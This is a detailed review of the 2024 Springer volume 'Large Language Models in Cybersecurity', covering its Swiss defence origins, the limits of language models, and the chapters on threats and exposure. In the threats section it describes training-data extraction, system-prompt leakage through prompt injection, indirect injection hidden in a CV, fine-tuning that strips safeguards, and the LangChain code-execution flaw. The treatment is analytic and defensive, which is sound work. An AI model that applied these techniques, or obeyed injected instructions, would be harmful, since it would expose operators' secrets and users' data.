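# "Large Language Models in Cybersecurity: Threats, Exposure and Mitigation" (Springer, 2024)

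## The book, its makers and its account of language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public, and companies soon began to build them into their own software. Kucharavy, Plancherel and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity: Threats, Exposure and Mitigation*, examine what attackers can do with these models, how far organisations and societies depend on them, and what defenders can do in response.

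The volume has 27 chapters in five parts. Part I (chapters 1 to 6) introduces language models, Part II (chapters 7 to 12) describes the threats, and Part III (chapters 13 to 17) covers adoption, investment, insurance, copyright and research trends. Part IV (chapters 18 to 25) describes defences, and Part V has two closing chapters, one on secure design. The contributors worked on the text from April to December 2023. Kucharavy edited the book with Octave Plancherel, Valentin Mulder, Alain Mermoud and Vincent Lenders, and Springer published the electronic edition on 31 May 2024. armasuisse, the Swiss federal office for defence procurement, paid for open access under a CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the text if they credit the authors and mark changes.

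### The Cyber-Defence Campus and its series

Four of the five editors worked at the Cyber-Defence Campus, which armasuisse founded in January 2019 to connect the defence ministry with universities and industry. Its main site is in Thun, and it has offices near the two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH in Zurich. The campus's *2024 Annual Report* lists its tasks as spotting cyber trends early, doing research and training specialists. Lenders, the founding director, led it until 2025, when *Dr Bernhard Tellenbach to be the new Head of the division Cyberdefence* (Cyber-Defence Campus, 2025) announced a successor from 1 November.

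The Cyber-Defence Campus' Technology Monitoring team is responsible for spotting trends, and the book series is one of its products. Measure 4 of Switzerland's National Cyberstrategy covers the "analysis of trends, risks and dependencies". The National Cyber Security Centre's *M4* page names the Campus as responsible for monitoring technical developments under Measure 4, and the Campus' *Technology Monitoring* (2023) ties the team's mission statement to the measure.

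Concern about dependence on foreign technology explains the choice of subject. When the Cyber-Defence Campus (2024) announced that an entire team now worked only on monitoring digital technologies, it noted that the defence ministry wants to be as technically autonomous as possible. Most language models, however, come from abroad. *Study results on threats and impacts of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the Campus's press release for the book, argued that a state like Switzerland has to understand where it depends on foreign makers and what risks that brings.

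The series began with *Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies* (2023). According to the Cyber-Defence Campus' *Books* (2025), that volume started as a commission from the Swiss Confederation, which asked the Campus to identify the 38 most relevant technologies in data protection and encryption and to estimate how they would develop until 2025. Fifty experts contributed. The volume on language models is the second in the series. The Campus' *Quantum Technologies* (2025) presents the third, which followed in December 2025.

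The second volume also has a closer predecessor, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023), a March 2023 review of the same technology with particular attention to Switzerland. Eight of the report's nine authors also worked on the book, seven as contributors and Lenders as an editor. Chapter 1's explanation of how models work and chapter 5's list of their limitations follow the report closely, in places word for word.

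In their March report, Kucharavy and colleagues worried that ChatGPT could now write Swiss German, whose dialects had long made it expensive for foreign propagandists to pass as locals. Chapters 1 and 5 of the book drop the Swiss focus, and a passage about Marie Heim-Vögtlin, a pioneering Swiss doctor, becomes one about Europe's first female doctors. Some judgements are also softer in the book. The report stated that models "cannot be entrusted with tasks requiring more reasoning abilities", even with extra tools, whereas the book states that nobody should trust them to reason correctly without verification. Chapter 1 also adds that some researchers doubt whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large enough models really do so, because they think the jump is an artefact of how testers score the models.

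### Contributors, review and reception

Of the 35 listed contributors, 15 work at Swiss universities, 13 at companies, five at the Campus and two at universities abroad. Seven of the 13 company authors belong to the AI team of the security company Sophos and wrote one chapter together. The other six come from IBM Research, Kudelski Security, Censys, Effixis, Secwest and Vijil. Kucharavy is the sole author of four of the six introductory chapters, and so of most of the book's general account of language models.

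The group was somewhat less independent of the Cyber-Defence Campus than these affiliations suggest. Kucharavy, whom the book lists under the university of applied sciences HES-SO Valais-Wallis, had earlier held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Campus. IBM Research, Kudelski Security and Effixis are among the Campus's industry partners.

The review process was closer to in-house quality control than to review at a journal, though this does not mean that the reviewers were lenient. Each contribution went through single-blind review, in which the reviewers know who wrote a text but the writer does not know who reviewed it. Other contributors did some of the reviewing and external experts did the rest. Three of the seven named reviewers, Cédric Aeschlimann, Julian Jang-Jaccard and Evgueni Rousselot, work at the Cyber-Defence Campus. Two more, Ana-Maria Cretu of EPFL and Edoardo Debenedetti of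 ETH Zurich, held fellowships from the Campus that began in 2023. The other two are Lionel Hort of the University of Lausanne and Damien P. Williams of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

The book contains some errors. In the preface, the editors credit a remark about software flaws to "Marcus Hutchinson of the NotPetya fame". They mean Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware, not NotPetya, in 2017. They also regret having to leave out social engineering with language models, although that is the subject of chapter 8. Chapter 1 gives the number of digits of pi that researchers extracted from GPT-2 as 834, while chapter 2 gives it as 824. A table in chapter 4 lists datasets "ranging from 18K to 1.2K", but the upper figure in the March 2023 report was 1.2 million.

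The book appears to have had no substantial independent review. Its two forewords praise it, but they were published as part of the book and are not independent. Florian Schütz, head of the federal cybersecurity office, calls it a contribution to Measure 4 and a valuable guide for the federal administration, and Jan Kleijssen, a former director at the Council of Europe, calls it a must-read. Other official mentions come from the institution that paid for the book: armasuisse issued the press release on 5 July 2024, the Cyber-Defence Campus repeated it on 16 July, and the 2024 annual report summarises the findings. None of these shows that an authority changed anything because of the book.

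The volume by Kucharavy and colleagues has modest citation counts. On 24 April 2026, the University of Luxembourg's repository showed nine citations in Scopus, 18 in OpenAlex and none in OpenCitations. Each chapter has its own identifier, so these totals may miss citations of single chapters. The repository also counted 15 downloads, but this is a very poor measure of readership because the repository had only offered the book since 19 December 2025 and most readers presumably go to Springer. There is even less evidence that the book is used in teaching. Phenikaa University in Vietnam files *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* in its digital library's "OER" collection, an abbreviation that usually stands for open educational resources, but this only shows that the library holds the book.

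### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, such as words or parts of words. It then turns each token into a list of numbers, chosen so that tokens with similar meanings get similar numbers. The network uses the text so far, called the prompt, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule, the sampling strategy, picks one token. The program adds it to the prompt and repeats the process until the text is complete.

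The rule for choosing the next token affects both the variety and the quality of the output. Always taking the most probable token gives much the same answer every time and can lead to a dead end, where the output degenerates into nonsense. Top-K sampling draws at random from the K most probable tokens, which adds variety but can produce a wrong token where only one continuation is right. Top-p sampling, which Kucharavy treats as the state of the art, lets the size of the pool vary. It collects the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold p and draws from those. If p is 0.9, the pool after "The capital of France is" might contain only "Paris", with a probability of 0.95, while the pool after "Once upon a time there was a" would contain dozens of nouns.

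The probabilities come from training. Developers show the network passages from an enormous body of text, with the last token of each hidden, then compare its predictions with the real tokens and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Earlier networks, called recurrent networks, had to process a passage token by token. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, which relies entirely on attention, a mechanism that computes how much each token in a text should count when the network processes another. The Transformer can process all positions of a training passage at once, so companies can split the work across many processors, and they began competing to build larger models.

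In chapter 1, Kucharavy gives two rules for how much training text a model of a given size needs. OpenAI's rule is about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Google DeepMind's is about 10. Under any fixed ratio, doubling the parameters doubles the text. Computing effort grows roughly with the product of the two, so it quadruples, as Kucharavy says. The figure of 10 appears to be half what it should be. DeepMind trained its model Chinchilla according to its own rule, and the table in chapter 4 lists that model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter.

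### What counts as a large language model

In chapter 1, Kucharavy defines an LLM as a model that predicts tokens probabilistically from its training data and the user's input, has more than 100 million parameters, and was trained on more than 1 billion tokens. Smaller models also count if they belong to a family whose larger members meet these conditions. The definition follows researchers' usage before 2022 and is much broader than the everyday sense of the term.

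BERT, for example, is an LLM under this definition, although people mostly use it to classify texts. It predicts tokens hidden anywhere in a sentence, so a strict test of *next*-token prediction would exclude it, but the chapter's phrase "probabilistic token regression" covers it. The definition excludes the original Transformer but includes ELMo, even though ELMo is a recurrent network. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, and a version of OpenAI's code model Codex with only 12 million are included because of the model families they belong to.

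The thresholds do not quite produce these classifications. ELMo's standard release had about 94 million parameters, slightly too few to qualify. The larger of Vaswani and colleagues' two 2017 models had 213 million, so only the amount of training text could exclude it. The real difference is probably that researchers adapted ELMo and BERT to many tasks, while the original Transformer was a translation system.

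The exact boundary of this definition matters little for security work, but its breadth affects the book's argument. A finding about a model with under 3 billion parameters and a finding about GPT-4 both count as findings about "LLMs", and chapter 5 relies on both.

### Why chapter 5 holds that models cannot be factual

Chapter 5 is about "fundamental limitations", by which Kucharavy means limits that will remain until the architecture changes. Kucharavy argues that a model learns only which continuations are likely during training, so its internal encoding can represent sequences of words that tend to occur in a given context but not logical connections. Kucharavy draws conclusions about facts and reasoning from these two premises. The chapter also describes a limit on long documents, which results from how much text a model can take in at once.

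By this reasoning, a model that goes only by likelihood gets a fact right only when the single likely continuation happens to be true. Kucharavy tested this on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. "The capital of France is" produced "Paris", and so did "The capital of France is not". The prompt about Switzerland's capital produced a remark that it was "not as impressive as most other European cities".

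Better training data would not solve the problem. Meta trained its model Galactica on scientific articles and withdrew it within 72 hours of its release in November 2022 because its confident answers were often wrong. Search tools help only in part, because the model still has to identify what the user wants to know, write a suitable query, receive a correct result and summarise it without adding anything. Kucharavy also sees a trade-off that no engineering would remove. People value these models for their flexibility in writing sentences that are not in the training data. An invented fact is also such a sentence, so suppressing inventions would reduce some of that flexibility.

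Kucharavy's main figure, a factual error rate of 20 to 30% for GPT-4 depending on the category, comes from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI designed the questions to be adversarial, so the rate is weak evidence of how GPT-4 performs in everyday use. The GPT-Neo test shows what a small model does without further training. In chapter 4, Ljiljana Dolamic explains this further training, in which developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to get better ratings. After that step, the model no longer simply continues web text in the likeliest way. The first premise was therefore incomplete by the book's own account, although training for better ratings does not guarantee true answers either.

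If developers can train a model towards accurate answers, its errors can become rarer, so "cannot be factual" is too strong. But users cannot tell from a lower error rate which answers are wrong, so they still need to check the statements that matter to them, as Kucharavy recommended.

### Reasoning and long documents

Kucharavy's boldest claim in the chapter is that models have no reasoning abilities beyond what they have "repeatedly encountered in the training dataset". As evidence, Kucharavy cites the arithmetic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. It could add and subtract two- and three-digit numbers, but its performance collapsed on longer ones. Kucharavy rates its multiplication of two-digit numbers as only slightly better than random.

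That last description is too harsh. Brown and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems correctly. That is unreliable, but better than chance, since a random guess among thousands of possible products would almost never be right.

Kucharavy knew that adding a phrase such as "Let us reason step by step" to a prompt makes a model write out intermediate steps and raises its scores. The chapter attributes this to the phrase steering the output towards worked examples in the training text. If so, the improvement does not contradict the claim. Calculators and mathematical software such as Wolfram Alpha also help, if the model calls them when needed and reads the results correctly.

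This premise no longer holds. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system partly built on a language model, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. It wrote its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. A year later language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The organisers set fresh problems every year, so the models cannot simply have repeated solutions from their training text. If the claimed limit is only that models must use familiar steps, it no longer rules out anything that matters, because most human proofs also consist of familiar steps.

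The mistake is to infer what a model can compute from how developers train it. The training objective scores the network's outputs but does not determine what the network can learn to compute to produce them. A network that tracks whether an argument is valid will predict the next line of a valid argument better than one that does not. Developers have also since added training that rewards answers for passing a check, so models no longer learn only from likely continuations.

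The milder warning, against trusting a model's reasoning without verification, holds up rather well. The proof checker Lean lets mathematicians accept a proof without trusting the system that wrote it, but someone who asks a model whether a company's network is safe usually has no such checker.

Kucharavy's evidence on long documents was already dated in 2023. The chapter's figure for GPT-3's window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 2,000 tokens, or about two pages. Kucharavy concludes that even the largest models cannot answer questions that draw on several places in a large document. Engineers have largely solved the problem of window size. Anthropic had offered a window of 100,000 tokens since May 2023, and Google followed with a million in 2024.

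Kucharavy's second argument does not depend on window size. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in between. A large window only means that the text fits, so it is still worth testing whether a model given a 500-page contract finds a clause on page 250.

Several other warnings in the chapter do not depend on the premise about reasoning, because they follow from what is in the training text. That text stops at some date, so a model without search has no information about later events. It includes slurs, threats and instructions for crimes, which a model can reproduce in reply to a harmless prompt. It also carries old prejudices. Wan and colleagues (2023) had found gender bias in a test involving letters of recommendation, and Kucharavy repeated the test with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat and reports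 the same behaviour. The training text also contains private information, such as telephone numbers and email addresses, which a patient attacker can sometimes get the model to repeat.

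## Threats: what attackers can do with language models and to them

The introduction to Part II distinguishes deliberate misuse of language models from the new weaknesses that companies can introduce by building models into their software. Chapters 7, 9 and 10 deal mostly with these weaknesses. Chapters 8, 11 and 12 cover how scammers, propagandists and people looking for exposed machines can use the models.

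### How training data leaks

Language models store some passages of their training text, which researchers call memorisation, and can later reproduce them word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this. Many researchers had assumed that memorisation hardly happened in practice, because large models predict new text almost as well as text they were trained on. But that similarity is an average over all the text, so it doesn't rule out memorisation of individual passages.

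Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 to generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages to which the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. OpenAI checked these against the training data, and the researchers counted 604 as memorised. Many were harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and log files. But 46 contained names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

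In chapter 7, Beat Buesser of IBM Research draws a stronger conclusion than this study allows. He writes that a name or phone number had to be in the training data only once for the model to leak it, but Carlini and colleagues counted the documents that contained a string, not how often it appeared in them. They list nine random strings that GPT-2 memorised from a single document each, where the strings appeared between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the whole dataset about 12 times, so the model processed even the rarest of these strings about 120 times. In a separate test, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every listed web link that appeared at least 33 times on one page, and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer.

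For companies deciding what to train on, a phone number in the signature of every message in a long email thread is probably a bigger risk than one mentioned once. Removing duplicate documents does not remove the repeated signatures, because they are all in the same document.

Chapter 7 also covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Buesser cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that leaks were most likely when developers retrained only the final part of the model, a very popular method. Huang and colleagues, however, found that models reproduced memorised email addresses but failed to link them to particular owners.

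### Can developers stop the leaks?

In chapter 5, Kucharavy argues that nobody can fully prevent such leaks in current models, partly because of the attention mechanism and partly because fine-tuning a model to refuse leaves some unlikely ways around the refusal, which a determined attacker can find.

Strong evidence supports the second reason. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT and made it emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use, according to the summary in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024).

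Later models also leaked memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, yielded 10% or less. These figures are conservative because the team counted only long, nearly exact matches. The results show that the safeguards of 2025 did not reliably contain memorised text. But famous novels are an easy case because the web has many copies and quotations of them, so personal data such as a stranger's phone number may be harder to extract.

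Such percentages also depend on what researchers count as a match. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes a paper's finding that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted any run of five matching words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the target passages, which may have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine, so the dispute is about how much the models had memorised.

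Kucharavy's first reason is weaker. Developers can train a model that uses attention under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. This gives a real guarantee, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it usually makes the model worse and training longer. It is also hard to apply to web text, where one person's details may appear on many pages. Kucharavy was therefore right about the models people use, but the obstacle is these drawbacks of private training, not the attention mechanism. Chapter 5's advice to train models only on public information is sound either way.

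### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

If a secret is in the prompt, attackers do not need the training data to obtain it. An application's operator usually gives the model instructions in a system prompt. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from a user or an outside document as an instruction, against the operator's intent.

In chapter 10, Terry Vogelsang of Kudelski Security compares the problem to SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever the user typed. If a form asks for a customer number and the attacker adds a condition that is always true, the database treats that condition as part of the command and returns every customer instead of one.

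Vogelsang's clearest example is a chatbot that checks a customer's identity before restoring access to a lost account. Its system prompt contains John Doe's date of birth, phone number and last purchase, along with instructions to ask three questions and return "True" if the user answers correctly. An attacker who knows none of the answers asks the model for its instructions, and the model lists them along with John Doe's details.

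The model can do this because it receives the system prompt and the attacker's message as one sequence of tokens. It can use any part of that sequence in its reply, and no access rights restrict what it uses. The operator could add an instruction to keep the details secret, but this would only be more text, which the model would probably follow but might not. The design has another flaw, which Vogelsang does not discuss. The model also decides whether the answers given are correct, so an attacker might get it to return "True" without learning any of them. An ordinary program that stored the answers and did the comparison itself would avoid both problems.

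IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to reveal the instructions Microsoft had given it. The same weakness could expose a customer's data.

However, the comparison with SQL injection can be misleading. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from user input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

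Attackers can also instruct a model indirectly, through text it processes. David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. If it can use tools, operators should assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to them.

Vogelsang mostly avoids the mistake that David C describes. Chapter 10 uses SQL to explain where the problem comes from and concedes that protecting an application completely is nearly impossible. But Vogelsang also expects "LLM firewalls", filters that block known attacks, to mature over several years as website firewalls did. This seems too hopeful because, as David C points out, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. A website firewall is also only a second line of defence for software that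 programmers can repair, whereas nobody yet knows how to repair the model behind an LLM firewall.

### Insecure code suggestions

Programmers increasingly let models write code, and in chapter 9 Sebastiano Panichella of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences explains how this can introduce security flaws. Models learn from public code, much of which is old. The training data may contain many more examples of an outdated, unsafe method than of its safer replacement, so the model is likely to suggest the unsafe one. Attackers can also poison the training data by publishing code with flaws that are hard to notice.

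Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name. Code that uses the package may then run without any visible problem. This is an exception to Panichella's reasoning that invented code is a smaller danger because it will usually fail to run or visibly misbehave. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist.

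In its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools, measured how often models suggest vulnerable code, which Chapter 9 does not do. It gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, and the resulting code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models did not do much better. Veracode chose tasks in which such flaws were possible, so the 45% figure does not apply to all generated code.

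In chapter 26, Ciarán Bryce and colleagues cite a study suggesting that code written with a model's help is about as insecure as code written without it. That would still be a problem if programmers check suggested code less carefully than their own, or produce much more code with a model's help.

### Scams and phishing

Chapter 8, by the Sophos AI team, is about phishing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money. Criminals used to have to choose between cheap mass emails that fooled few people and carefully researched messages to a few valuable targets. The team argues that criminals no longer have to choose, because language models can write personalized messages at very low cost.

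The team built a fake online shop to demonstrate the danger. They used AutoGPT, a program that lets a model break a list of goals into steps, edit files and run code. The site had product pages, pictures of the shop and its supposed owner, a spoken testimonial, a fake Facebook login and a checkout page that asked for credit card details. The team reports that a single command could produce hundreds of such sites.

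The preparation took more human work than that suggests. The team had to extend AutoGPT to call separate programs for images and audio. The model also could not design an attractive website from a description, so the team gave it an empty shop template to fill in. They did not test whether the shop would fool anyone. The demonstration is good evidence that fake shops were becoming cheap to make, but not that they would earn more money.

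The Sophos team's other case is a real *sha zhu pan*, or "pig butchering", scam, in which criminals feign romantic interest and then steer the victim into fake cryptocurrency trading. One scammer had written in poor English and once sent a message in the wrong language. After the victim lost money and broke off contact, the victim received a long, flowery and fluent letter. The team concluded from its style that a language model had written it. This is plausible, although a scammer could also have copied the letter.

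Heiding and colleagues (2024) later measured how often people click on links in phishing emails written by language models, which the chapter does not. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they sent emails to 101 participants. A system that researched its targets and wrote the messages without human help got 54% of its recipients to click on a link. Human experts also got 54% to click, while generic phishing emails got 12%.

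The rate was much lower in another test. For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters worked with Heiding and sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The two tests used different groups and emails, so neither figure is a general success rate. The comparison within the first experiment is more informative and supports the Sophos team's argument, since the automated emails worked as well as the experts' and took far less labour.

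### Propaganda on social media

In chapter 11, Raphael Meier of the Cyber-Defence Campus examines sock puppets, fake accounts that pose as ordinary users to influence public debate. A language model's text is useful to the people running these accounts only if it conveys the intended message, persuades readers and is very hard to tell apart from human writing.

Meier thought that models largely met all three conditions in 2023. Training on human ratings had made them better at producing the message the user wanted. Bai and colleagues had found that texts by GPT-3 influenced people's views on policy about as much as texts by humans did. Neither readers nor software could reliably recognise generated text, but the behaviour of fake accounts could still reveal them. Researchers had identified a network of Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT by the way the accounts acted together.

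The evidence on persuasion has since become much stronger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to 19 models about political issues. Conversations changed opinions more than a fixed message did, and further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

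However, these participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas users of a social network can scroll past. Meier notes that producing text is the easy part of an influence operation, which also needs a network of accounts that people see and believe. Even with better text, it is unclear whether such operations achieve much. Meier reports that researchers disagree, with some finding strong limits and others real consequences.

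Meier also points out that once people know fake text is common, a politician can dismiss an authentic document as the work of AI, even if nobody believes the propaganda itself. Legal scholars call this the liar's dividend.

### Finding exposed machines and software flaws

Chapter 12 describes a more modest tool, CensysGPT. The company Censys runs a search engine for devices and services on the internet, and CensysGPT turns plain questions into the engine's query language. Without learning the syntax, a user can ask for Russian machines that run remote-desktop or file-transfer services. The author, Aidan Holland, works for Censys and gives examples of successful translations but no error rate. The tool makes such searches easier for beginners, but experienced attackers could already write these queries.

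CensysGPT finds machines but does not look for flaws in their software. Part II has no chapter on models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them, which is probably its most important omission. Chapter 12 cites a paper on PentestGPT, a system that uses a language model to help testers break into computers, but only to support a remark about linguistic and cultural differences.

Other chapters come closer to predicting the problem, but each covers only part of it, and the book does not connect the parts. In chapter 26, Bryce and colleagues describe models that write malware and models that find and repair flaws in code. But they present finding flaws mainly as a way to help defenders, and do not consider attackers using the same ability. Chapter 24, by Dragos Ruiu, is about red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Ruiu discusses automated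 attacks on language models in detail, but mentions cyberattacks on other systems only in a list of possible misuses.

Timing explains some of this. Fang and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* in April 2024, four months after the book's contributors finished writing. They gave GPT-4 tools and tested it on 15 publicly known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when it had their official descriptions and 7% when it didn't.

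In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

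In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, October 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared attackers with similar models would act before websites could install the fixes. Within five days of the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

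## Exposure: how the book tracks use, money and liability

The PHP flaws caused alarm because so many websites depend on PHP. Part III of the book covers a similar dependence on language models, which Kucharavy and colleagues call exposure. Its five chapters use the term to mean how far organisations and societies rely on these models and what they could lose through them, though the introduction to Part III does not define it.

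A threat is something an attacker can do, such as prompt injection. A bank has no direct exposure to that threat if it uses no language models, but a great deal if its chatbot can move money. Measured risk is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the risk is $20,000 a year.

None of the five chapters gives such a figure for language models. Chapter 13 quotes a survey on adoption, chapter 14 measures investment, chapter 16 reviews the law and chapter 17 analyses the vocabulary of research papers. Chapter 15 comes closest, with a method for estimating companies' potential losses, but the method had been applied only to cyber-risk in general.

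### Adoption and the spread of agents

In chapter 13, Zachary Schillaci of Effixis divides the market into providers that train their own models, integrators that adapt models for particular products, and users. A company can depend on a provider it has never dealt with if the software it buys runs on that provider's model.

Integrators can also make a model less safe by fine-tuning it. Schillaci cites Qi and colleagues, who found that a handful of specially designed examples can undo a model's safety training. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and found that even harmless examples could weaken the safeguards.

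Schillaci's main adoption figure comes from McKinsey's 2023 survey, in which about a third of organisations used generative AI in at least one business function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024) soon superseded it, putting the share at 65%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89%, but that figure covers regular use of any kind of AI, so it is not comparable with the earlier two.

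McKinsey's surveys are also a poor guide to businesses in general. 36% of its latest respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 17 to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The Census question covers only the previous two weeks, which lowers the figure somewhat. Even so, Schillaci's "one-third of organizations" was probably far too high for ordinary firms in 2023.

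Weighting firms by their number of employees is more useful for judging exposure, since a failure at a large employer affects more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Schillaci called agents "far from fully functional" in 2023 but already considered them dangerous. An example is a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, traces it to a component called LLMMathChain, which ran Python code that the model wrote to answer maths questions. An attacker could word a question so that the model wrote code to read passwords from the server, for example, and the component would run that too. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the database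 of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

LLMMathChain was hardly an agent, since it followed fixed steps and planned nothing. This makes it a stronger example, because running a model's output as code is dangerous even if the model is bad at planning, so even an agent that works poorly can let an attacker in.

Agents have since become common in large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the software with coding agents. These organisations are now responsible for any flaws in that code.

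Schillaci's description of agents is therefore out of date, but his warning about what they can access matters more than it did in 2023. The adoption figures do not measure that access. An agent that summarises meetings creates much less exposure than one that issues refunds, but both count as one agent in use.

### Investment before ChatGPT

In chapter 14, Loïc Maréchal of the University of Lausanne examines funding because it influences which models get built. Crunchbase, the database of investments in private companies that Maréchal used, had no category for language models, so Maréchal chose the three nearest ones: artificial intelligence, machine learning and text analytics.

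For each quarter from 2010 to mid-2022, Maréchal calculated each category's share of all recorded funding. AI companies' share rose from about 0.01% to as much as 7.5%. Their share of post-money valuations (what companies are worth immediately after an investment) reached 15% but could fall below 5% within a quarter.

Maréchal attributes these swings to investors' uncertainty, but a few very large deals may explain them just as well. In text analytics, a single $100 million investment in Blip, a Brazilian messaging company, caused a spike in average funding.

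The data were of little use for studying language models in any case, because Maréchal downloaded them in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the AI category also included companies working on other technologies, such as image recognition. The chapter partly makes up for this with funding totals from company websites: $11.3 billion for OpenAI, $7.6 billion for Anthropic and $505 million for the French company Mistral.

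A second list, of cybersecurity companies that rely on AI, has much smaller totals. Its largest entry, Shield AI at $1.1 billion, does not belong there because the company makes software for military drones. Without it, the largest total is $107.5 million, so the gap between companies that build models and companies that secure systems was even wider than the chapter suggests.

The geographical figures are probably the most useful for the Swiss government. American companies received 54% of AI funding and Chinese companies 24%, while Switzerland received half a percent. This supports the Cyber-Defence Campus's concern about dependence on foreign makers. The chapter proposes no measures for regulators, although a few large providers should be easier to supervise than thousands of separate users.

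Maréchal planned to estimate investors' returns once companies that build language models went public. The chapter gives expected returns only for the broader AI and machine learning sectors, at about 67% and 59% a year. It puts total funding for private AI companies from 2010 to 2022 at $124 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 equals about 8% of that total.

### Insurance

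Chapter 15, by Maréchal and Daniel Celeny of the Cyber-Defence Campus, begins with the incentives of software companies, which are under pressure to release new features quickly, while the cost of weak security is unclear until something goes wrong. Insurers have to estimate this cost to set premiums. If they charge less for better security, companies can save money by improving it.

Insurers had almost no record of losses from language models in 2023, and even ordinary cyber losses are hard to predict. Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, which the chapter cites, found an average loss of $6 million but a median of $170,000, because a few losses were very large.

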